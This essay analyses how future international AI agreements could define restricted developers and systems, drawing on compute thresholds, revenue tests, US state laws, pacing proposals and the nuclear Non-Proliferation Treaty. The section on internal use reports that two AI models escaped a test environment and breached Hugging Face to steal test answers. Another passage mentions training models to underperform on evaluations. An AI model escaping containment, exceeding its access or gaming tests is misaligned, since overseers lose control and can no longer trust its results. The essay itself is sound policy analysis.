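# How future AI agreements should define which developers or systems are restricted

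## What an agreement's dividing line has to do

An international agreement on advanced AI would be a set of promises between states about how companies and governments may build and use the most capable AI systems. Hardly anyone wants these promises to cover all software, so the drafters need to define which developers and systems the duties apply to. Those that meet the definition are called covered developers and covered systems. Most of the debate is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

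Suppose an agreement covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step in a computer, and a model's training compute is the total number used to train it. Company A trains a model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Company B trains one with 0.9 × 10²⁵. If the agreement imposes the duties proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), Company A must let auditors examine its model, information security and governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes can halt its work if the risks look unacceptable. Company B has no duties under the agreement and can release its model immediately. Yet the two models may be equally dangerous, and B's may even be more capable if its engineers found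 better algorithms.

An agreement could instead keep the same line but let any developer already above 10²⁵ on the day of signing carry on, while forbidding everyone else to cross. Company A would then be a privileged actor, one that the agreement allows to do what it forbids to others. Company B, a tenth short of the line, would be a restricted actor because it could not lawfully cross it.

### Burdens and privileges

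Safety laws mostly work like the rule in the first version of the example, placing duties on the leading developers that smaller ones escape. The best-known treaty that follows the other pattern is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. Early leaders face audits and delay when the dividing line imposes duties, but when it grants privileges they gain an advantage that can outlast their lead, usually called entrenchment. Duties can also favour leaders, because a rich company may find an expensive duty easier to bear than its smaller rivals do.

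An agreement could give the privilege to an international institution that does not exist yet, rather than to whoever is ahead today. Scholefield and colleagues' survey of treaty proposals includes one by Tolga Bilge that would let only a joint international laboratory develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and would let nobody go above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would give a multinational consortium a similar monopoly above 10²⁴ FLOP. Whether rivals would see such an institution as neutral would presumably depend on who hosted and staffed it.

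History gives some reason to doubt that formal equality is enough. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which every nation would have surrendered nuclear technology to an international body with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal, yet it did much better. Boudreaux and colleagues say this was because both superpowers had by then become vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. This explains the superpowers' support better than it explains why states without the weapons accepted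 the treaty.

### Where in a model's life a line could fall

To build a frontier model, a developer needs very large numbers of specialised chips, which it houses in data centres or rents. Few companies make the most advanced chips, and governments already restrict access to them. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get under US licence in November 2026. The US Commerce Department had just tightened the rules on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A dividing line based on chips would cover anyone who holds or rents them, including people who want them for weather forecasting.

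The developer then trains the model, first by running huge amounts of text and other data through it to adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Later stages add further training, such as practice on programming tasks with a reward for correct answers. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether it should count only the first stage. If it does, a developer can stop the first stage just below the threshold and put the rest of its effort into the later ones.

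Companies often use a finished model internally before any customer sees it. Staff test it and use it to write code and run experiments for the next model. Models can cause harm at this stage. Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and reached the open internet. They then breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. One of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never meant to release, so a rule that took effect only at release would not have applied to it.

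Release is still the easiest moment for outsiders to observe, and the US government has intervened at that stage. In mid-2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full rollout of one of its own models after officials judged its capabilities to be similar. By the time of release, though, the developer has already built the system and may have been using it for months.

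The last stage is copying. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who downloads or steals it can run the model without having trained anything. A developer can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Someone with a stolen copy of Company A's model might own a few servers and have used no training compute. A definition that counted only training would not restrict that person.

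### Four tests for a definition

**Accuracy** means restricting what is dangerous and nothing else. Nobody can measure danger directly, so a definition relies on a proxy that is easier to measure. Training compute is the common choice because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Scholefield and colleagues describe it as an initial filter and report the objection that the link between compute and capability is an observed regularity, not a law of nature.

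**Verifiability** is whether the other parties can find out which side of the line someone is on. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes the optimistic case that inspectors working on site in laboratories and data centres, questioning employees and examining the hardware, would make an unapproved training run very hard to hide. This kind of inspection suits chips and buildings better than measured ability, since small changes in the wording of test questions can shift a model's score, and a company could train its model to underperform.

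**Legal stability** is whether a party can know its duties in advance and rely on them. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires, so even a fixed compute threshold corresponds to more capable systems two years later. Miotti and Wasil want states to meet at least once a year to revisit the threshold, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for revising it as often as every couple of months.

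**Fairness to latecomers** means that a state or company arriving after the signing could reasonably accept the place the agreement gives it. The test is partly moral and partly practical, because a state that finds the terms insulting can stay outside. Hatz reports the criticism that a "club" of advanced states controlling the key inputs would deepen global stratification. Critics make the same complaint about the nuclear regime.

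The tests of accuracy and verifiability can conflict, as two rules proposed in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, show. One rule would make each frontier company spend at least 70% of its computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes. Auditors with good access can check those shares, but the rule slows a careful company as much as a reckless one and does not restrict what either does with the remaining 5%. The other rule would limit risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would allow, say, less than 1% a month. This is much closer to the rule's purpose, but it relies on judgements about which competent assessors could differ, and companies would press them for low numbers. The group prefers the risk limit if a government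 could run it well, but concedes that a hostile or incompetent government could do more damage with it.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No binding international agreement restricts frontier developers. The closest is a convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, intended to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A convention with that aim would not cap anyone's training run, even once in force. The convention had 21 signatories in June 2026, but it needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states (Wahl, 2025, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence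 and Human Rights* page, with signatures up to June 2026, lists one ratification, by the EU, and no date of entry into force.

Other international efforts are further from being binding. The United Nations (2026) describes the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) reports that delegations from 163 countries attended and that the outcome was a summary by the co-chairs.

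The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and quotes President Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". Inside the United States, six large technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

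What exists beyond this is proposals, and most of them belong to one of three families.

A *halt* would forbid everyone from developing AI past some point. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until it has strong public support and scientists widely agree that it can be safe. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories to the call. Under one draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation used in training, measured in FLOP, and ban dangerous research. On paper a halt gives no one special rights, but whoever owns the best existing systems keeps them unless the agreement provides otherwise.

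*Licensed development under oversight* lets developers continue work above the line if they meet certain conditions. Scholefield and colleagues' treaty takes this approach, and Company A's position in the opening example shows what it would mean in practice. How much development is licensed depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to produce positive evidence that a system is safe, whereas far more would be licensed if regulators had to prove danger first.

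*Pacing* means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. AI Futures Project treats it as controlling when systems above a given capability appear. Besides the two rules described earlier, the group suggests letting companies automate their AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. It would also accept a complete pause as a stopgap.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

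Pacing became central to the debate on July 28, 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the letter with 1,224 signatures, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 by August 2. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

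Its signatories argued that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may need more time, but any company or country that slows down alone puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, complained that the wording understated the danger.

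The Hugging Face breach had become public a week earlier, and it changed how industry leaders talked about AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, paused some of the company's training and said afterwards that the world might have to pace AI development. In September, the lead sponsors of three US state laws on frontier AI urged the companies to coordinate at once, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published. They said joint pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

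The July letter asks for tools, which it can do without defining who must use them, and it gives no definition. It refers to "the frontier" without a compute figure or capability score to mark where the frontier begins. The list of signatories could not serve as the definition either, because it lacks a major developer, Elon Musk's SpaceX (which now includes xAI), as thezvi noticed. The signatories had different ideas about how many parties a deal would need. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

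## Choosing whether to bind states, companies, systems or activities

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter did not specify who would have to slow down. A treaty must, because each duty needs someone to carry it out. Its drafters can sort states into groups, put duties on companies that fit a description, attach conditions to particular AI systems, or restrict an activity regardless of who performs it. Most proposals combine these approaches, and each can be evaded in a different way. A company might evade some rules by moving its headquarters and others by hiding its spending, and which is easier may vary by company.

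### Sorting states

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control that sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in 18 allies and partners, such as Britain and Japan, could import advanced AI chips almost freely, while buyers in China, Russia and about twenty other countries under US arms embargoes could import practically none. Every other country, including Poland and India, fell into a middle tier and could receive roughly 50,000 advanced chips through the end of 2027, unless its companies or government negotiated better terms with Washington.

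A rule based on location is clear and fairly easy to check, because an official can apply it by reading an address. But it is much less accurate at identifying risky buyers. A Polish weather service and a Polish company training a frontier model would have drawn on the same national allowance, while a reckless developer in Britain would have faced no such limit. The obvious way to evade the limit was to buy through somebody else. Officials anticipated some of this and classified companies by the location of their headquarters, so a Chinese firm gained nothing by opening a branch in Malaysia. But small orders did not count towards the national allowance, so a determined buyer could have split a large purchase among many front companies.

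The department announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. One reason it gave was the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had placed in the second tier. A treaty with the same tiers would need those countries to sign it.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes dividing states by a criterion they could meet by changing their laws. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international AI agency had certified its domestic regulation of frontier AI. The agency would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. India's access to these chips, for example, would then depend on how it regulated its developers rather than on the US government's view of India.

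The proposal has leverage because the chip industry is concentrated. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. By comparison, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of states that export nuclear technology, has to watch between six and 59 manufacturers for each of the goods it controls.

Losing chip imports would matter little to a state that makes its own chips or has already stockpiled enough. A company in an uncertified state could also rent chips in a certified one. Belfield's plans for domestic regulation would help with this, because they build on reporting of large foreign cloud-computing jobs. Belfield concedes that the scheme becomes much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, make large concentrations of chips unnecessary.

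### The case for regulating large developers

A few companies do nearly all frontier training, so drafters could define those companies directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that US law should work this way. (Dean Ball has since joined OpenAI.) Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Regulators need to act before harm occurs, so the law has to rely on a proxy for danger.
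2. The properties of a model make a poor proxy, because their connection to danger keeps changing.
3. Many dangers come from how a company works and not from any single model.
4. The companies at the frontier are few and large, and they change more slowly than their models.
5. The law should therefore apply to developers above a certain size and look at their risky activities as a whole.

Few people would dispute the need for a proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a law applied only once a model was found to be dangerous, a company could avoid it by not checking.

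Their main evidence against relying on model properties comes from September 2024, when California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and OpenAI released o1. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of at least $100 million. The o1 model reasons at length before it answers, so its performance depends on the computing power it uses while answering as well as on its training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

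The point about company practices rests on plausible cases more than on evidence. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign state steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, such as a very capable agent that has no secret information about pathogens and a weaker model that has some. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which US regulators supervise as organisations because bad management can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug already on the market rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later.

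It is less certain whether companies change slowly enough. The United States has an estimated five to ten frontier developers, and legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. But spending on AI has been growing fast, so a fixed dollar threshold will cover more and more ordinary companies unless it is raised.

Their sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. A covered developer might then have to report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its systems, without anyone needing to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

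Ball and Ramakrishnan worry most that dangerous capabilities will spread to developers well behind the frontier, whom a size test exempts. They admit that they have no very good answer. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a similar warning in its findings. Exempting these developers matters more for an agreement meant to prevent anyone from getting AI help with biological weapons than for one that only controls the pace of the most advanced systems.

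### Revenue, spending, "and" and "or"

SB 53 succeeded the vetoed bill. It was the first US law on frontier AI safety and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law defines two levels of developer, as quoted in DLA Piper (2025). A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

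New York chose the same two figures when it amended its law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a model when deploying it and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

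In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a different test, written mainly for the US federal government. It would cover a developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, provided that its annual AI revenue is above $500 million or its annual research and development budget for AI is above $1 billion. Anthropic could be accused of regulatory capture for drafting the definition of its own industry, but its compute threshold is a tenth of California's and therefore stricter. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶ FLOP, all made by OpenAI or xAI, and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These are outsiders' estimates, so the list is probably incomplete. Anthropic's revenue cutoff has become more lenient since July 2025, when it suggested about $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new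 transparency framework for frontier AI models*.

The words that join the conditions matter as much as the numbers. Take four imaginary developers:

- A newcomer has trained a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spends $2 billion a year on AI research, but has sold nothing.
- A lean company has trained one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, earns $600 million from AI and spends $300 million on research.
- A reseller earns $900 million from products that run on other companies' models, and does little training or research itself.
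- A university consortium has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a research budget of $200 million.

Anthropic's test covers the newcomer because of its spending and the lean company because of its revenue. It excludes the reseller because it trains no large models, and the consortium because it neither earns nor spends enough. If developers had to meet all three conditions (compute, revenue and spending), the agreement would cover none of the four. It would cover all of them, including the reseller, if meeting any one condition were enough.

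Careless punctuation can have a similar effect. "Compute above 10²⁵ FLOP and revenue above $500 million or research above $1 billion" could be read as covering a driving-software company that spends heavily on research but has never trained a large general-purpose model. Anthropic avoids this problem by listing compute as one criterion and either revenue or research spending as the second. The same layout would be a sensible precaution in a treaty with several official languages.

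Drafters also have to specify which revenue or spending counts. Under SB 53, a supermarket group that trained a model above the threshold would be a large frontier developer because of its grocery sales. Anthropic counts only revenue from AI, which would exclude grocery sales but require someone to decide how much of a search engine's advertising income comes from AI. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, uses computing costs. It would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on a model and more than $100 million on models in total over 12 months. CSIS thinks its sponsors had in mind R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that reportedly cost only about $6 million to train, after a long and much more expensive series of experiments.

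| Definition | Training compute | Revenue | Spending | Conditions to meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, "large" developers | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million from any source, previous year | None | Both |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over $500 million a year from AI | Over $1 billion a year on AI research | Compute, plus revenue or spending |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan, sample clause | None | None | Over $1 billion on AI research, last year or planned this year | Either year |
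| Michigan HB 4668 | None | None | Over $5 million on one model; over $100 million on all models in 12 months | Both |

### Newcomers, state laboratories and affiliates

A new laboratory could raise $4 billion and train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP before selling anything. California and New York would treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a risk framework. Both laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so if the laboratory's revenue passed $500 million in February 2027, it would not become "large" until January 2028. A spending test would close most of this gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan's version would cover the laboratory soonest, because it includes planned spending.

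A government laboratory is harder to cover than a company because it may have no revenue and its budget may be secret. The RAISE Act defines a developer as a "person", meaning an individual, a company or some other nongovernmental body, so a military laboratory could train a model of any size without counting as a frontier developer. That is a reasonable choice for an American state legislature, but a treaty with the same wording would restrict companies and not governments. A state could then avoid the restrictions by moving its best developer's work into a ministry. To prevent this, the treaty would have to prohibit states from doing whatever it prohibits companies from doing, regardless of revenue or spending.

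A developer might also try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among several firms that each spend less than the threshold. The RAISE Act addresses this by adding together the revenue of affiliates, defined as anyone who controls the developer, is under its control or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that courts and bank regulators have long experience with such tricks, and that the tricks would be especially obvious in an industry with so few firms.

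This is convincing within one legal system but less so across borders, where investigators may be unable to find out who owns what. A cloud company can also supply a start-up with money and chips without controlling it, and the start-up's revenue would then be counted on its own. To address this, drafters could count computing power that a partner provides as if the developer had bought it.

### Coverage by signature

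An agreement can avoid definitions by covering whoever signs it. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As the National Law Review describes it, companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an outside auditor. An independent board committee would receive the results.

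The accord is meant for every company that develops and deploys frontier models, but only the signatories have promised anything. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which had been missing from the July letter. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

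The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, so a signatory that abandoned it would risk little more than embarrassment. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing.

Still, a list of names is quick to agree, requires no measurement, and leaves no doubt about who is on it. However, it goes out of date as soon as an unlisted company catches up, and companies left out of the negotiations have little influence on what the others agree. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports complaints of this sort from smaller laboratories in early August, when the White House met the large developers about frontier regulation. The accord allows for its commitments to become law over time, and legislators would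 then need either a definition or a longer list.

### Rules attached to a model

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers to compare frontier models to aircraft. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that a qualified third party should test any model above a compute threshold for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Aviation regulators certify the design of an aircraft, whereas bank regulators supervise the bank, so Amodei's comparison suggests a different kind of rule from Ball and Ramakrishnan's. The aircraft comparison works best if most of the danger is already present in the finished model, and less well if the danger depends on what the company does with the model afterwards, such as giving it more computing power or connecting it to other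 systems.

A rule on models covers well-funded newcomers. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to every general-purpose model above its compute threshold, however little the developer earns. The European AI Office can also designate models individually, so a model just below the threshold may still be regulated.

Rules that apply to individual models have to define when a modified model counts as a new one, which is difficult because developers adjust their models constantly. Treating every adjustment as a new model would create constant paperwork, but if adjustments never counted, a company could get one model approved and then gradually turn it into something quite different. New York counts later training towards a model's total and requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version, though developers and regulators could disagree about what is substantial. A company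 could also stay below the threshold by running hundreds of small models together.

An earlier draft of the RAISE Act tried to cover models made by distillation. Legislators removed this provision, and CSIS suspects they saw that naming one technique was a weakness when developers could find others. The final text defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model, which would exclude a company that bought a finished model and never trained one of its own.

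A rule that restricts systems is most exact when it names them. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that barred people without US citizenship from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Nobody could dispute which systems the directive covered, but a list of named models does not cover their successors.

### Rules on what developers do with computing power

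A rule can instead restrict an activity, whatever kind of organisation carries it out. Such rules can easily be too broad. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer could have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

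The pacing rules from AI Futures Project have a much narrower target. They would require companies to devote at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to published safety research. The group expects companies to look for ways around these minimums, so it would forbid a developer from buying back training data that an outside firm generated with the developer's model, and from training new models on records of its customers' use.

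Much safety research also makes models more capable, and an outsider can seldom separate the two. The group would therefore require companies to publish the results of this research and, with a few exceptions, the code. A company that used its safety share to build better models would then pay for the work and give the benefits to its competitors. The group suggests starting the share at 5% and raising it to 25% once the arrangement produces useful safety research without too much progress in capabilities.

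But a percentage does not limit the total amount of research. A company with a million chips could use the remaining 5%, or 50,000 chips, for research. If it grew to four million chips, it could use 200,000 and still comply. Only an absolute cap, which the group lists as another option, would prevent this.

A laboratory without customers could not devote 70% of its chips to serving them, so the rule would force it to leave most of its hardware idle. Newcomers and state laboratories, which escape a revenue test, would therefore face the tightest limit. An established company might split its customer business and its research into separate firms, so regulators would again have to count affiliates together. Because the rule applies to frontier companies, it would also still need a definition of them.

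If the rule in an international agreement ended, chips that had been serving customers could all switch to research at once. The group warns that progress might then be very fast.

### How a treaty reaches companies

Treaties bind the states that join them, and companies are not normally parties, so treaties usually restrict companies by requiring each state to pass a law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires its members to prohibit people and companies on their territory from doing what it forbids states to do, and to back the prohibition with criminal penalties. An AI agreement could work the same way. Each member would write the treaty's definition of restricted developers or systems into national law, and a national regulator would apply it. A company that broke the law would face penalties at home, and a government that failed to enforce it would violate the treaty.

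Belfield would add incentives for both companies and governments. Governments could refuse to let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips unless it accepted regulation, and the international agency could withhold certification from a government whose regulation was too weak.

A treaty's definition can change when countries write it into national law. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that American states with similar thresholds may count training compute differently, so that a model is covered in one state but not in another. California and New York worked from the same figures, but only New York exempts universities' academic research. Countries with competing AI industries would have stronger reasons to interpret a definition in their own companies' favor. A treaty should therefore contain the full definition, including the exemptions and the method of counting compute, and let members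 choose only the penalties and the regulator.

The main prohibition would apply to the state and everyone under its jurisdiction, including ministries, newcomers and buyers of finished models. Revenue and spending tests would determine only which developers have the more expensive duties, such as publishing a risk framework or paying for audits.

National laws also need to reach companies based elsewhere. The RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, even in part, so a company that moves its head office to another state is still covered if it has customers in New York. If every member of a treaty adopted the same wording, a developer could escape only by training, selling and running its models entirely in countries that had not joined. How much the developer would lose depends on which countries stay out. If the United States or China did, it would still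 have a large market and plenty of chips.

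## Drawing the line at a fixed date

A treaty that applies to states and everyone under their jurisdiction still needs a test for who may do what. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty uses a fixed-date cutoff, which sorts actors or systems by what they had done by a named date. Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "has manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before January 1, 1967 (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states.

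### What the definition requires

Shaker (1980), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, divides the definition into three conditions. A state had to make a nuclear device, explode it, and do both before the date. (Shaker was a member of the Egyptian delegation during the negotiations.)

Because a state had to have made the device itself, the definition left out countries that only had access to an ally's bombs. West Germany was the important case, since the United States kept weapons in Europe for German forces to use in a war. The state also had to have exploded the device, which outsiders could detect with seismographs and air samples, whereas a bomb in a bunker may leave no trace abroad. The cutoff date limited the list to five countries: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

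The wording covers nuclear explosives meant for peaceful uses as well as bombs. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to dig canals with nuclear explosions, and the US delegation pointed out in 1966 that any country able to do this could also build a weapon.

The definition does not depend on how many weapons a state has or how good they are. China had tested its first bomb only in October 1964, yet it got the same status as the United States. Alva Myrdal, Sweden's negotiator, saw four groups of countries: the superpowers, others with some nuclear weapons, those that could build them, and those that clearly could not. She wondered whether one treaty could fit such different situations, but the drafters settled on only two groups.

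Shaker also found a hypothetical gap. A state that had secretly tested a bomb in 1966 could have revealed the test years later and claimed the status of a nuclear-weapon state.

### How the date got into the treaty

The first US draft, of August 1965, defined a nuclear state as one with independent power to use nuclear weapons as of a date that was left blank. A revised version in March 1966 referred to states "controlling" nuclear weapons and also left the date blank. The Soviet draft had no definition and distinguished only between states that possessed nuclear weapons and those that did not. Britain's representative objected that, without a date, a state could delay ratifying until it had built its own bomb. A country that was only holding another country's weapons might also count as possessing them.

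In April 1967 D. G. Brennan of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, discussed using a different event, a government's decision to build or acquire a nuclear explosive. This would have covered countries that had bombs but had never tested one. But governments can keep such decisions secret for years.

The United States and the Soviet Union put the final wording of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff, January 1, 1967, into their joint draft of August 24, 1967, and nobody changed it afterwards. Timerbaev (1999), a former Soviet diplomat, explains in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that without a cutoff, a state could build a bomb after the treaty took effect and move into the nuclear category. He gives no reason for choosing that particular day. No new country is known to have tested a bomb between China in October 1964 and India in May 1974, so any date in between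 would have produced the same five states. It was more important that the date had already passed almost eight months before the draft appeared.

The definition is oddly placed in the clause on when the treaty takes effect. Shaker traces this to earlier drafts, which required every nuclear-weapon state that signed to ratify before the treaty could start, so readers needed to know which states these were. Brazil noticed that China, which was hostile to the treaty, could sign it and then block it by never ratifying. In May 1968 the drafters therefore required ratification only by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, along with forty other states. They left the definition where it was, although by then it mattered mainly for the treaty's prohibitions. Drafters of an AI agreement with a privileged class should check that a company's home government couldn't hold up the whole agreement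 in the same way.

Most objections to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were to its division of states into those allowed nuclear weapons and those not, rather than to the cutoff date. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified US documents, Italian officials resented their "second-class status" and Brazil considered the treaty an affront to its sovereignty. Australia's prime minister did not want to give up the nuclear option for 25 years without knowing what would happen in the region. Some refusals also led to others, since Pakistan would not join without India, and Argentina and Chile would not join without Brazil.

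Two of the five privileged states, France and China, also objected. The French embassy in Washington complained that the draft "sanctions the supremacy of some countries" over the rest, according to *Aims, Limitations and Achievements*. A Chinese commentator accused Washington and Moscow of wanting to remain "nuclear overlords". Neither country joined the treaty until 1992, so offering a state privileged status may not be enough to win its support. Even so, the treaty's promises on disarmament and peaceful nuclear energy helped it win approval in the UN General Assembly in June 1968, by 95 votes to 4 with 21 abstentions.

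### India, Israel and the end of the Soviet Union

On May 18, 1974, India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. Its government called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion experiment" and denied any intention of producing weapons. India had never joined the treaty, so it had not broken a promise. The test also did not improve India's legal position. Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US arms control agency, had already told American senators that the definition would exclude any country that acquired nuclear weapons after the date.

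If India had joined the next day, it would have been a non-nuclear-weapon state, because the treaty has no third category, and it would have been forbidden to make the kind of device it had just exploded. According to Shaker, a country in this position could only stop making nuclear explosives or get the treaty amended, which requires the consent of all the nuclear-weapon states that are members. NTI's *Understanding the Text of the Treaty* notes that Pakistan and Israel face the same obstacle. All three countries are still outside the treaty.

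Israel's case is different because it has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons or testing one. Shaker, writing in 1980, could report only speculation about the Dimona reactor, which Israel had built with French help. An arsenal like this falls outside the definition whatever the cutoff date, because no explosion has been established. South Africa also built a few bombs without exploding any, then gave them up and joined the treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The rigid definition probably helped here, because South Africa had no claim to a special status that others would have had to bargain away.

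When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Article IX(3) of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not specify which successors inherit a state's nuclear status. All four had belonged to the state that made and exploded the bombs, and the first Soviet test, in 1949, took place in Kazakhstan. Governments settled the matter by negotiation, and in the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan promised to join the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies lists Russia with the Soviet Union's 1968 signature and 1970 ratification, Belarus as a new member in 1993, and the other two as new members in 1994.

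### Past dates and announced dates

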